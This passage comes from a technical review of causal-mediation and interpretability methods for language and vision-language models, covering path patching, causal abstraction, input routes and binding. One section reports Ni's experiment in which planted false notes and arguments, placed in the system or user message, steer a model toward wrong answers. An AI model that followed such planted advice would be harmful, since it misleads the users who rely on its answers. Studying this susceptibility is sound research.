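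Before any training, scores were already 0.07 to 0.11 higher with text than with audio, so the two inputs were not equally easy to answer from. The forgetting gap is also concentrated in one type of question. In Qwen2-Audio, questions about the content of the sound have the largest gap, and they account for about 60% of the total gap despite making up only about a fifth of the test items. These may be the questions where a verbal description helps most. Liu and colleagues removed questions that overlapped heavily with the descriptions, and they found no correlation between the remaining overlap and the size of the gap. This makes it unlikely that the model was just copying words, but it doesn't rule out that descriptions are easier to answer from than recordings.

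Another control comes much closer to holding content constant. A speech synthesiser read the descriptions aloud, and the audio went through the model's whole audio stack. The same descriptions were also given as ordinary text for comparison. Both versions started phase 2 at 0.777. The text score then fell by 0.302 and the speech score by 0.292, a gap of 0.010 that was not statistically significant. On the log-probability measure, the gap was 0.081, which was significant but only about a quarter of the gap between recordings and descriptions. A further control kept the input as text and added one extra processing layer, which changed the fall by only 0.002.

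Liu and colleagues use these controls to rule out depth, the possibility that audio survives better because it passes through more layers. They conclude that "input representation" is the dominant factor, which undermines most of the case that the route matters. Synthetic speech and piano music pass through the same encoder and the same connections. If the route protected the music, it should also have protected the spoken description, and it mostly didn't. The two audio inputs differ in that one contains words and the other contains music, which is a difference in content, or at least in how explicitly the content appears. One could define "route" to include the form of the input, but then nearly any change of input would count as a change of route, and the claim that routes matter could hardly be false.

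Liu and colleagues warn that these controls may underestimate the effect of depth, because the model's speech encoder was already well trained on clear speech and one extra layer is small compared with a full audio encoder. The two versions in each control also began phase 2 level with each other, so an explanation based on text's head start predicts the lack of a gap equally well.

### The same words as text and as a picture

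Content is easier to keep the same with written questions than with music, because nobody can write down exactly what a recording contains. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They also asked each model to transcribe the picture, and their main analysis keeps only the questions where the model got every letter and digit right. This is a sensible practical test of the first premise, since it checks that the content is available to each model on the image route.

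The models still gave different answers. The proportion of questions with the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Low scores may partly reflect inability, because a model that can't solve a problem may give a different wrong answer each time. On a set of newly written equations, Phi-3.5 transcribed everything correctly but scored 0% for consistency, and it solved only about 1% of the equations in any form. A better measure counts only the questions that a model solved in at least one form. GPT-5-mini failed 8.7% of these in another form, which is hard to attribute to inability.

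The direction of the effect also varies between models. On the equations, Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2% from text and 75.2% from pictures, while the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 solved 14.0% from text and 33.3% from pictures. van Sprang and colleagues found that the colour and resolution of the text affected accuracy even when the model could read it, so "the image route" covers more than one condition. A correct transcription shows only that the model can extract the words when asked to. It may not do so when told to solve the problem. Telling models to transcribe the problem before solving it helped some of them and made others worse.

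*TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies in-context learning, where a model has to work out a task from examples in its prompt. A program first generates a sequence of shapes, such as pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle, and applies a hidden rule to it. If the rule is to select the second shape, the answer is "heart". The program then renders the sequence both as a list of names and as a picture. The two versions of a prompt therefore have the same examples in the same order, the same final question and the same answer, which is always text. There are 12 shapes and 38 rules.

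With 16 examples in the prompt, six open-weight models were on average 20 percentage points more accurate with text than with pictures. The gap for individual models ranged from 12 to 29 points. It was largest for rules that select a shape (17.5 to 49.4 points) or rearrange the sequence (13.2 to 41.4). For rules that test a relation, such as whether two neighbouring shapes match, it was never more than 4.3 points. But on six of the ten relation tasks the models were close to guessing with either input, so the small gap isn't evidence that they handle text and pictures equally well.

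The content here is the same, or as near as anyone is likely to get, but the gap combines several parts of the route. In the text version, the word "heart" is already in the prompt and the model can copy it, whereas in the picture version the model has to recognise the shape, name it and keep track of where it was. To find out which steps cause the gap, Xue and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on five of the rules with large gaps. When they stated the rule and gave no examples, GPT-5.4 got 100% with text and 81.0% with pictures, and Qwen got 97.6% and 45.4%. Learning the rule from examples can't be the only difficulty, since a large gap remains when there is no rule to learn.

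Xue and colleagues also closed the gap by adding an instruction to look for a shared rule, then letting the models reason before answering, and finally putting a caption with the correct shape names next to each picture. GPT-5.4 reached 99.0% on pictures before the captions were added. Qwen was at 61.8% at that stage, and the captions raised it to 97.0%, slightly above its score with text alone. They describe this as recovered performance on images, which seems right for GPT-5.4 but doubtful for Qwen. The captions supply all the content through the text route, so Qwen could have ignored the pictures entirely.

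All of these results come from clean drawings of simple shapes. With photographs, experimenters could not generate the content first and then render it twice, so they would again have to judge whether a description leaves anything out.

### One paragraph in three places

Moving a paragraph within a prompt is the opposite case. The content stays the same, word for word, but isolating one route is surprisingly difficult.

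People who build applications on language models often want to know whether a model gives more weight to the system message, which usually comes from the developer, or to the user's message. A test that puts a claim in the system message in one run and in the user's message in another typically changes the claim's position as well as its channel, because the system message comes before the question and a note from the user typically comes after it.

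*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) separates the effect of channel from the effect of position by adding a third slot. The paragraph appears at the end of the system message, at the start of the user's message just before the question, or after the answer options. Moving it from the first slot to the second changes the channel but hardly changes the position, because only the boundary between the messages moves. Moving it from the second slot to the third changes its position within the same channel.

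The model was Qwen3.5-27B, and the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions, with the options cut to four. Ni selected 300 questions the model had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. The paragraph recommended the wrong option the model was most likely to choose. A bare note only named the option, as in "Note from the session organiser: The answer is B." A longer version added a persuasive but false argument. Without any advice, the model got 0.9% of the questions wrong. The table gives the model's error rates with the advice, averaged over two speakers (an organiser and another participant) and over confident and hesitant wordings.

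| Advice | End of system message | Before the question, user's message | After the options, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| Note with false argument | 61.7% | 67.2% | 40.4% |

The usual comparison uses only the outer two columns. With these numbers, it can be split into a part for channel and a part for position:

bare note: 10.9 − 21.7 = (10.9 − 14.3) + (14.3 − 21.7) = −3.4 − 7.4

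false argument: 61.7 − 40.4 = (61.7 − 67.2) + (67.2 − 40.4) = −5.5 + 26.8

At a fixed position, the system message was slightly less persuasive than the user's message, both for bare notes and for arguments. If position is not controlled, a test of bare notes alone would suggest that this model gives its system message less weight, and a test of arguments alone would suggest that it gives it more, but both results would mostly reflect position.

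The paper's title fairly summarizes the results for arguments, where position outweighs channel by about five to one. For bare notes, the ratio is closer to two to one, and the result depends more on the wording. Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt that used only confident notes. The false argument again did far more harm before the question than after the options (61.5% against 37.4%). For the bare note, the figures were 12.5% and 15.0%, a difference of 2.5 points, compared with 13 points for the corresponding confident notes in the original wording.

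Position and content also interact strongly, as the four-cell test defines interaction, so the effect of position on this model depends on the kind of advice. Moving the paragraph from after the options to the system message lowers the error for a bare note but raises it for an argument, and the two changes differ by 31.8 points.

It is unclear why an argument works better early. One possible reason is that attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so only advice that comes first can influence how the model processes the question and every option. A bare note may add little to that processing and benefit more from appearing just before the model starts to answer. Ni measured only the answers, so neither explanation has been checked against the model's internals.

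A comparison should also hold the speaker and tone constant. Attributing the note to an organiser or a professor instead of another participant raised the error by about 10 points for bare notes and about 25 for notes that included the argument. A real developer's note is likely to sound more official than a user's, but a comparison that reproduces this difference changes the content along with the channel.

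A second experiment tested whether a model sticks to an earlier answer because the answer is its own. Ni used 100 less secure questions and replayed the model's correct reasoning before the wrong advice arrived. In one version the reasoning appeared as the model's previous turn, and in the other the user's message quoted it as another participant's solution. The replay reduced the effect of a bare note by 22.3 points in the first version and 22.2 in the second. With a false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8. So most of the protection came from having the worked answer in the prompt, regardless of who was said to have written it, though the data can't rule out an ownership effect of about five points.

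These results come from one model on one benchmark, with one family of advice texts. This limitation matters more than usual because models vary enormously in how easily advice changes their answers. Ni cites a study in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of the tested model's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A model trained more to prioritize system messages could easily show a larger channel effect.

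Some evidence from other models suggests that the direction of position effects varies. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five worked examples between the start and end of the system message and the start and end of the user's message, using ten open models. This design doesn't fully separate channel from position, because the end of the system message comes before the question and the end of the user's message comes after it. Only the comparison between the end of the system message and the start of the user's message nearly isolates the channel. Averaged over models, examples at the very start of the prompt helped most. On a set of arithmetic problems, though, moving them from the start to the end lowered the share of improved answers from 42% to 11% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and raised it from 21.5% to 88% in the 70-billion-parameter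 version.

### The label on a stream and what is inside it

The model receives a single sequence of vectors and has at least two ways of telling which channel each part came from. One is an explicit marker, such as a special token that signals an image or the word "Caption:" in front of a sentence. The other is the content itself, since the vectors from an image encoder differ from the vectors for words. Swapping the markers changes only the first of these cues.

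Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, separated the effect of content from the effect of route by pairing each image with a caption for a completely different scene and asking the model what was in the image or what was in the caption. Their measure, selectivity, is the share of answers that describe the source in the question minus the share that describe the other source, leaving out answers that fit neither. It is 1 for a model that always reports from the right source, 0 for one that can't tell the sources apart, and −1 for one that always reports from the wrong source. They tested both orders of image and caption wherever the model allowed it, so that the model couldn't use position to identify the source.

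They then removed the markers or swapped them, so that "Caption:" came before the image and the image marker came before the sentence. If models relied on markers alone, removing them should have reduced selectivity to about 0, and swapping them should have made it negative. In the three strong models they examined closely, both changes lowered selectivity, but it remained clearly positive. When the marker and the content disagreed, the content usually had the stronger effect.

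This average combines very different results for the two sources. The changes did little harm on questions about the image, but selectivity for questions about the caption fell to around zero or below. An image is recognisable whatever label precedes it, whereas a short sentence needs a label to identify it as a caption. Hua and colleagues tested this idea by changing what they called the sentence. Tampering with the markers made little difference when the prompt and the question called it "text", but a great deal when they called it a "document". Two of the three models were also nearly perfect when the made-up names "Dax" and "Wug" replaced the usual markers, so they can use labels that have no meaning of their own.

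For the second premise, this means that changing a label is a different intervention from changing a route, and how much they differ depends on the source. The label may be nearly all that distinguishes two pieces of text, but an image and a sentence also take different routes through the network, and changing the label leaves most of each route in place.

The label also spreads beyond the position where the experimenter put it. Hua and colleagues ran a model with its markers intact and saved the activations at the positions of the image and the caption. They then copied these into a run without markers, which is an interchange intervention with the intact run as donor. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this raised selectivity for the caption from around zero to about 0.6, so the model had encoded the label in the vectors for the content. Copying those vectors to move the content therefore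 moves part of the label as well.

In a last experiment, the researchers trained two small vectors to confuse the model, adding one to the image's activations and the other to the caption's. When they added the vectors at the markers, in the early and middle layers, Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost always reported from the wrong source. This effect was much stronger than that of exchanging the markers. It is good evidence that an experimenter can exert a lot of control over which source the model reports by intervening at the marker positions. It is not good evidence that the model normally uses the same directions, because the training could have produced any vector that worked. The intervention also damaged more than the label, since one of the misled answers was "A of food on table."

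## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

The label "Caption:" can affect a model's answer partly through the activations of the caption that follows it. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect passes through those activations and how much bypasses them.

### Two inputs in one run

Let *Y* be the outcome, *M* the mediator (an internal activation or a group of them), and *M*(*x*′) the mediator's value when the input is *x*′. The nested counterfactual *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) is the outcome when the input is *x* but the mediator is set to *M*(*x*′). It is called nested because one hypothetical, *M*(*x*′), is inside another.

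In a network, an interchange intervention on *M* gives this outcome when *x*′ is the donor and *x* is the recipient. The intervention is also a swap across two routes, because the route through *M* carries content from *x*′ while every other route carries content from *x*.

Suppose input 0 is "The nurse said that", input 1 is "The man said that", and *M* is the output of a few attention heads. *Y* is the answer margin of "he" over "she", minus its value for the nurse prompt. The numbers are invented.

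| | *M* as under "nurse" | *M* as under "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network gets "nurse" | 0 | 2 |
| Rest of the network gets "man" | 1 | 5 |

Starting from the nurse prompt, the effects are:

total effect = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 5 − 0 = 5

natural direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 1 − 0 = 1

natural indirect effect = *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 2 − 0 = 2

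The direct and indirect effects add up to 3, which is 2 less than the total effect. The remaining 2 appears only when both routes carry "man", and it is twice the interaction as the four-cell test defines it. If we start from the man prompt and change back to "nurse", the direct effect is 5 − 2 = 3 and the indirect effect is 5 − 1 = 4. These add up to 7, which is 2 more than the total effect.

As in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, the direct and indirect effects add up to the full effect of 5 if they are measured from different starting points, as 1 + 4 or 3 + 2. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) call the effects without the extra 2 "pure" and the effects with it "total", so their pure direct effect is the natural direct effect above.

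People also ask about natural direct effects outside statistics. Robins and colleagues repeat Judea Pearl's example of a 1996 court opinion on employment discrimination, where the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. This question is about a natural direct effect when qualifications are the mediator.

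### What a "proportion mediated" means

Researchers often summarise such results as the proportion of an effect that a mediator accounts for. In the example, this proportion can be correctly calculated in three ways from the same four numbers. It is 2/5 = 40% if it means the share of the total change that appears when only the mediator changes, and 4/5 = 80% if it means the share that disappears when everything except the mediator changes. Averaging over both starting points gives 3/5 = 60%.

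The two measures can differ by as much as the whole effect. Suppose the margin rises only when both routes carry "man". Changing the mediator alone then does nothing, so by the first measure it mediates 0% of the effect. Leaving the mediator unchanged while changing the other route removes the whole effect, so by the second measure it mediates 100%.

The word "proportion" is also misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is +4, with no interaction, the total effect is 1 and the proportion mediated is 400%. A paper that reports a proportion should therefore state which ratio it used and give the total effect, and preferably all four cell values.

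### Gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, applied these definitions to several sizes of GPT-2, an early open language model. Their outcome *y* is a ratio of probabilities, with the answer that goes against the gender stereotype on top. After "The nurse said that", the smaller probability belongs to "he":

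*y* = *p*(he)/*p*(she) = 0.03/0.22 ≈ 0.14

Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. Because the ratio varies so much between sentences, the total effect is the new ratio divided by the starting one, minus 1, or 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. The direct effect is the change from replacing the word while holding the mediator at its "nurse" value. The indirect effect is the change from keeping "nurse" but giving the mediator its "man" value.

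They studied two kinds of mediator. To test neurons (single numbers within an activation), they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, and intervened at the position of the profession. To test attention heads, they used prompts like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" in the input and used the attention weights as the mediator. Swapping these weights changes where a head reads from, but not what it reads there.

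In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had the same effect as intervening on all of them, and the most important heads were in the middle layers. Only 4% of neurons were needed, mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer after them. On one of the two sets of pronoun prompts, the total effect rose from 0.249 in GPT-2 small to 1.049 in the largest version, compared with 0.066 in an untrained network. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models absorb more bias, though on the profession prompts the effect didn't grow steadily with size.

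In the profession results, the total effect includes both bias and the ordinary knowledge that a man is usually "he". A model with no stereotype about nurses (*y* = 1) but a ratio of 13.1 after "man" would still have a total effect of 12.1. Some of the neurons may therefore carry that knowledge and no stereotype. The pronoun prompts don't have this problem, because changing the pronoun shouldn't change an unbiased model's prediction of who was screaming.

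The embedding layer's large effect on the profession prompts is also unsurprising. A word enters the network only through its embedding, so replacing every neuron there is the same as replacing the word. The small number of neurons needed is more informative. Although 10 heads match the combined effect of all 144, the other 134 may still have effects that cancel out, because heads can push in opposite directions.

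For the top heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in such a nonlinear model. Small effects may explain much of this, because a single head changes the ratio too little to show whether the effects add or multiply. If a head raises the ratio by 5% and the rest of the network raises it by 20%, together they raise it by 25% if the effects add and 26% if they multiply.

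### Why these effects are hard to identify in people

In a medical study, the nested counterfactual describes a patient who receives the treatment but whose mediator has the value it would have had without the treatment. To observe this, a doctor would have to withhold the treatment, record the mediator, and then treat the same patient while holding the mediator at the recorded value. This is impossible except where a crossover trial is valid.

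Statisticians therefore estimate the average from different people, using what Pearl called the mediation formula:

E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] = Σ_*m* E[*Y* | *X* = 1, *M* = *m*] · *P*(*M* = *m* | *X* = 0)

Here *X* is the treatment. The formula weights the treated patients' average outcome at each value of the mediator by how common that value is among the untreated. It requires that a patient's outcome under treatment, with the mediator fixed, be independent of the mediator value the same patient would have had without treatment. These two never occur together, so no experiment on the treatment and the mediator can check the assumption.

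Robins and colleagues construct a case in which it fails. Some villagers join a trial that randomly assigns ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, and has a clinic to treat a dangerous side effect. Outside the trial, people have no clinic and buy ivermectin if they want it. The quantity of interest is how well people would see if they had the clinic but chose for themselves whether to take ivermectin.

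Some villagers are more willing than others to accept any treatment, so they are more likely to take ivermectin outside the trial and to use the clinic inside it. The people who would choose the drug are therefore the ones the clinic would help most. We can't see this in either setting, because willingness doesn't affect who gets ivermectin in the trial, and there is no clinic outside it. The formula would give the wrong answer, and we couldn't detect the error even by randomising both trial membership and ivermectin.

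A network avoids this problem, because an interchange intervention gives the nested counterfactual exactly.

The computed effect depends on the starting input, as the nurse example showed, and on the pair of inputs, since "nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender. An average over 2,873 prompts is exact for those prompts but only an estimate for other sentences. The calculation also works for any group of activations, including one that has no meaning as a unit, so it gives the effect of the activations the experimenter chose to replace but does not show that they represent gender.

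### Splitting the treatment

Robins and colleagues propose avoiding nested counterfactuals altogether by dividing the treatment into components. Their example is smoking, with high blood pressure as the mediator and heart attacks as the outcome. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins in cigarettes cause them only in other ways. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers and the other harms of smoking. With *n* for nicotine and *o* for the other toxins,

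*Y*(1, *M*(0)) = *Y*(*n* = 0, *o* = 1)

The left side describes a patient who cannot exist, but the right side describes someone who smokes an unusual kind of cigarette, so a trial can check the estimate once such cigarettes are made. Nobody has to intervene on blood pressure, which also helps when it isn't clear what setting the mediator to a value would involve.

The equation depends on both assumptions about how the components act. If nicotine also damages the heart directly, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes still measures something useful, but it no longer measures the natural direct effect.

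A video is a treatment already split into two components, picture and sound. The mismatched cells of the four-cell test change one component and keep the other, so they measure the effect of each as an input. They isolate an internal mediator only if the content of each input stays on its own route, and attention mixes the two as soon as a later position reads from both.

### Single paths through a network

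An activation usually affects the output along several paths, so replacing it changes its effect along all of them at once. Path patching replaces the content on one path only. Earlier work had used it for connections between attention heads, and *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended it to any set of paths from input to output.

Their running example is a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its result to a running sum:

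*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times in this equation, once for each path. One path goes through both layers, two go through one layer each, and one skips both. The next step is to expand the network into a tree in which each path has its own copy of the input:

*G*_T(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₄

If all four copies are the same, the tree computes exactly what the network does. To test one path, the experimenter changes only that path's copy.

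As a made-up example, suppose *f*₀ doubles its input and *f*₁ squares its input. When every copy of *x* is 1, the output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. The table shows the effect of changing one copy from 1 to 0.

| Path that gets the new input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Through both layers (*x*₁) | 4 | −8 |
| Through *f*₁ only (*x*₂) | 7 | −5 |
| Through *f*₀ only (*x*₃) | 10 | −2 |
| Around both layers (*x*₄) | 11 | −1 |

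Replacing the output of *f*₀ wherever the network uses it would change the result by −10. In the table, −8 of this goes through *f*₁ and −2 goes straight to the output. But the four changes in the table add up to −16, while changing all four copies together gives only −12. The squaring makes the first two paths interact, so isolating single paths still leaves a remainder.

A tree also grows quickly. Each extra layer of this kind doubles the number of paths, and a transformer has many heads and positions as well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore start from a hypothesis about which paths matter. They keep the original input on those paths, put one replacement input on all the others, and measure how much the output changes. Their score is

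proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant paths replaced)/(average change with every path replaced)

A score of 100% means the other paths made no difference. The score can be negative if replacing some paths disturbs the output more than replacing all of them. Like the proportion mediated, the score isn't a share of a fixed total. In the nurse example, the hypothesis that only *M* matters scores 1 − 1/5 = 80%, and the hypothesis that only the rest of the network matters scores 1 − 2/5 = 60%.

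They tried this on induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated phrase. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model is likely to predict "athan". In the standard explanation, an early attention head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "athan" is marked as coming after "N". At the second "N", a later head, called the induction head, attends to the token with that mark and copies it.

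A head's attention weights depend on a query from the current position and a key from each position it might read. A third input, the value, supplies the content the head moves. Path patching can change each of these inputs separately, so unlike replacing a whole activation, it can separate content from route inside a network.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a small transformer with two layers of eight heads on 100,000 text samples. The standard explanation makes a claim about each of the three inputs:

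| Claim about the induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The value depends only on the token at that position | 64.1% |
| The key depends only on the early head | 53.3% |
| The query depends only on the current token | 48.7% |
| All three | 28.2% |

On this scale, a score of 0% means that an explanation does no better than the claim that the induction heads don't matter. The simple story is therefore a poor complete account of this network, even though the network contains heads of the right kind. Much of the information the induction heads use arrives by paths that the story leaves out.

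A high score would also have needed scrutiny. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if a model is usually confident and correct, replacing every path makes its predictions terrible. The score's denominator is then so large that even a bad hypothesis can score close to 100%.

### A variable with two values at once

Changing only *x*₁ in the example requires *f*₀ to send 0 to *f*₁, as if the input were 0, and 2 to the output, as if the input were 1. Statisticians call a variable that must take two values in this way a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their account. The problem arises whenever a path of interest and a path to be held fixed both run from the treatment to the same variable and separate only after it.

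In people, this makes the effect of the path impossible to identify from data on the variables involved, even with the strong assumptions behind the mediation formula. Suppose smoking changes a person's weight, and weight affects the heart both directly and through blood pressure. The same person can't have a smoker's weight for one of these routes and a non-smoker's weight for the other. Splitting the treatment into components doesn't help, because any combination of components still gives the person a single weight. Robins and colleagues prove that, under the usual causal model, their approach and the nested-counterfactual approach are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

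In a network, the tree expansion removes the conflict by giving each later component its own copy of *f*₀. The calculation is exact, but the original network never performs this computation, because in any single run it sends the same value of *f*₀ to every later component. The method can still show which connections carry information, but the size of the effect may poorly predict what the model would do with any real input.

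### Intended inferences and surface cues

Sometimes the mediator of interest is a reasoning step, and nobody knows which activations represent it. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) studied such a case in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

"I do not have any brown sugar" follows from "I do not have any sugar". Two features determine this. One is the relation between the words, since brown sugar is a kind of sugar. The other is the monotonicity of the context, meaning the direction in which it allows substitution. An upward context allows a more general word in place of a specific one, and a downward context, often one with a negation, allows the reverse. Leaving out unrelated words and contexts that allow neither, there are four cases:

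| | Specific word, then general word | General word, then specific word |
|---|---|---|
| Upward context | Follows | Doesn't follow |
| Downward context | Doesn't follow | Follows |

The intended route goes from the sentences to these two features to the answer. A model could also respond to surface cues, such as the word "not" or nouns that often accompanied one answer in training.

Rozanova and colleagues couldn't isolate the intended route, because that would require changing the monotonicity without changing the wording. Instead, they used two kinds of input swap. The first changes the words in a way that changes the correct answer, so the model's answer should always change. The second changes the words but keeps the relation between them, so the model's answer should never change. They did the same with contexts. The table gives the share of answers that changed in the word experiments,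 based on 22,640 swaps of the first kind and 25,960 of the second. HELP is a training set for this sort of reasoning, and the other names in brackets are standard inference datasets.

| Model (training data) | Answer should change | Answer should stay |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (SNLI) | 0.350 | 0.341 |
| BERT (SNLI, HELP) | 0.361 | 0.332 |
| RoBERTa-large (MNLI) | 0.613 | 0.343 |
| RoBERTa-large (MNLI, HELP) | 0.754 | 0.276 |
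| BART-large (MNLI) | 0.618 | 0.342 |
| BART-large (MNLI, HELP) | 0.766 | 0.268 |

BERT changed its answer about equally often whether or not it should have. The larger models did better, and training on HELP improved them both at changing their answers when they should and at keeping them when they shouldn't. But it also lowered their scores on ordinary benchmarks. RoBERTa's score on SNLI fell from 93% to 74%. When a change of context changed the monotonicity, the models trained only on standard datasets mostly failed to change their answers, even though the larger ones scored above 90% on benchmarks.

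Rozanova and colleagues call the first column a total effect and the second a direct effect, but subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the intended route's effect. The two columns come from different pairs of sentences, and shares of changed answers don't add up across routes. If a surface cue and the intended inference push a model in opposite directions, its answer may stay the same although both had an effect. For RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI, what they call the total effect of context was smaller than the direct effect. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to separate sampling and conclude that the two are comparable, which is reasonable, but it means that one can't be treated as a portion of the other.

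A model can also pass the word test perfectly by using a shortcut. If it ignores the context and answers "follows" whenever the first word is more specific than the second, its answer changes exactly when the relation changes. It then scores 1 and 0 while getting every downward context wrong. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI does something like this. Its results are consistent with this, since it responded to word relations fairly well but was the least sensitive of all the models to relevant changes of context.

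Such a shortcut is easy to miss because, as the table of four cases shows, the correct answer is a pure interaction between word relation and context. Neither factor has an effect when averaged over the other. Only a test that includes all four combinations can distinguish the right inference from a rule that uses only one factor.

The same fact caused a problem for the 2023 paper's definition of the total effect as the average prediction after a swap minus the average before it. If the cases are balanced, a model that is always right changes as many answers from "follows" to "doesn't follow" as the other way round, so the effect comes out as zero. The revised version, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), defines the effect as the share of answers that change. The word-pair results are identical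 in both versions, so the mistake was apparently in the formula and not in the calculation.

### Mediation as a case of causal abstraction

To test the intended route directly, researchers would have to find the activations that represent monotonicity and show that they behave as monotonicity should. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise by relating a detailed causal model, such as a network with all its activations, to a simpler one with a few meaningful variables.

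Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with an alignment between the two models. It assigns a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level variable and ignores whatever is left over. It also includes a rule for translating the values of each group into values of the high-level variable, for instance from a few hundred activations to "upward" or "downward". The high-level model *H* is an abstraction of the low-level model *L* if, for every intervention *i* on *L* that has a counterpart ω(*i*) in *H*,

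τ(Solve(*L*_*i*)) = Solve(*H*_ω(*i*))

Solve gives the values of all variables after the intervention, and τ translates them from the low level to the high level. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

Mediation is the case with three high-level variables, the input *X*, the mediator *M* and the output *Y*. If *H* is the chain *X* → *M* → *Y*, the output can depend on the input only through the mediator. The condition then requires

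*Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) = *Y*(*x*′, *M*(*x*′))

for every pair of inputs, so the mediator's donor always determines the output. The natural direct effect is zero and the natural indirect effect equals the total effect, whichever input comes first. This is complete mediation, and the nurse example fails the test because *Y*(0, *M*(1)) is 2 when it should be 5.

Adding a direct arrow from *X* to *Y* allows partial mediation. If *M* is the raw activations, such a model fits any network. It can fail to fit when the alignment maps many activations to one value, because all the activations that count as "downward" must then have the same effect on the answer, whether they came from a sentence with "not" or one with "without".

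Causal abstraction therefore requires more than a large indirect effect. In the natural-logic task, an experimenter could copy the activations thought to encode monotonicity from a run with a downward context into a run with an upward one. The high-level model predicts that the answer will change to "follows" if the first word is the more general one and to "doesn't follow" if it is the more specific one. A component that only made "doesn't follow" more likely could have a large average effect but would still fail half of these predictions.

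Real networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate versions. A common measure is the share of interchange interventions for which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. That share depends on which inputs the experimenter pairs and how closely the outputs must agree. More than one high-level model may score highly on the same network.

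## What a transplanted internal state carries

Suppose a prompt states that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie. The donor run asks what Ann loves, and the recipient run asks what Pete loves. Copying the activation at the last token from the donor into the recipient changes the recipient's answer from "jam" to "pie". At least three high-level models predict this result of the interchange intervention. The activation may hold the finished answer, "pie". It may hold the name "Ann", which later layers use to look up the answer in the prompt. Or it may hold a pointer to the second clause, whatever that clause contains.

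If the transplanted state carries a finished answer, the content comes from the donor. A name or a pointer only determines where later layers read, so the content comes from the recipient's prompt. This test can't distinguish these possibilities because both runs contain the same facts in the same order. Giving the two runs different facts, arranged so that each possibility predicts a different answer, separates them.

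### A different prediction for each mechanism

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built pairs of this kind to study binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things belong together. Here is their example:

| | Recipient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
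| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

They compare three mechanisms, each of which stores one variable:

- The positional mechanism stores the number of the clause that the question is about. In the donor this is 2, and the recipient's second clause gives "jam".
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question and looks up its partner. The word is "Ann", and in the recipient Ann loves ale, so the answer is "ale".
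- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer word itself. The donor's pointer leads to "pie", which also appears in the recipient, so the answer is "pie".

If the activation carries none of these, the answer should stay "tea".

The reflexive mechanism points to an answer the model has apparently already found. The model needs this pointer because attention only reaches backwards. Suppose the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" The activation at "Tim" can't include what Tim loves, because "tea" comes later in the text. A later search for the name that goes with "tea" would find nothing there. The model has to work out at an earlier stage that the answer is Tim, and then pass on a pointer to that word.

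Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, each made up of items that belong together, like a person and a food. The three predicted answers could fall anywhere in the list, so a preference for one part of the list couldn't be mistaken for one of the mechanisms. The researchers copied the whole activation at the last token, from the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

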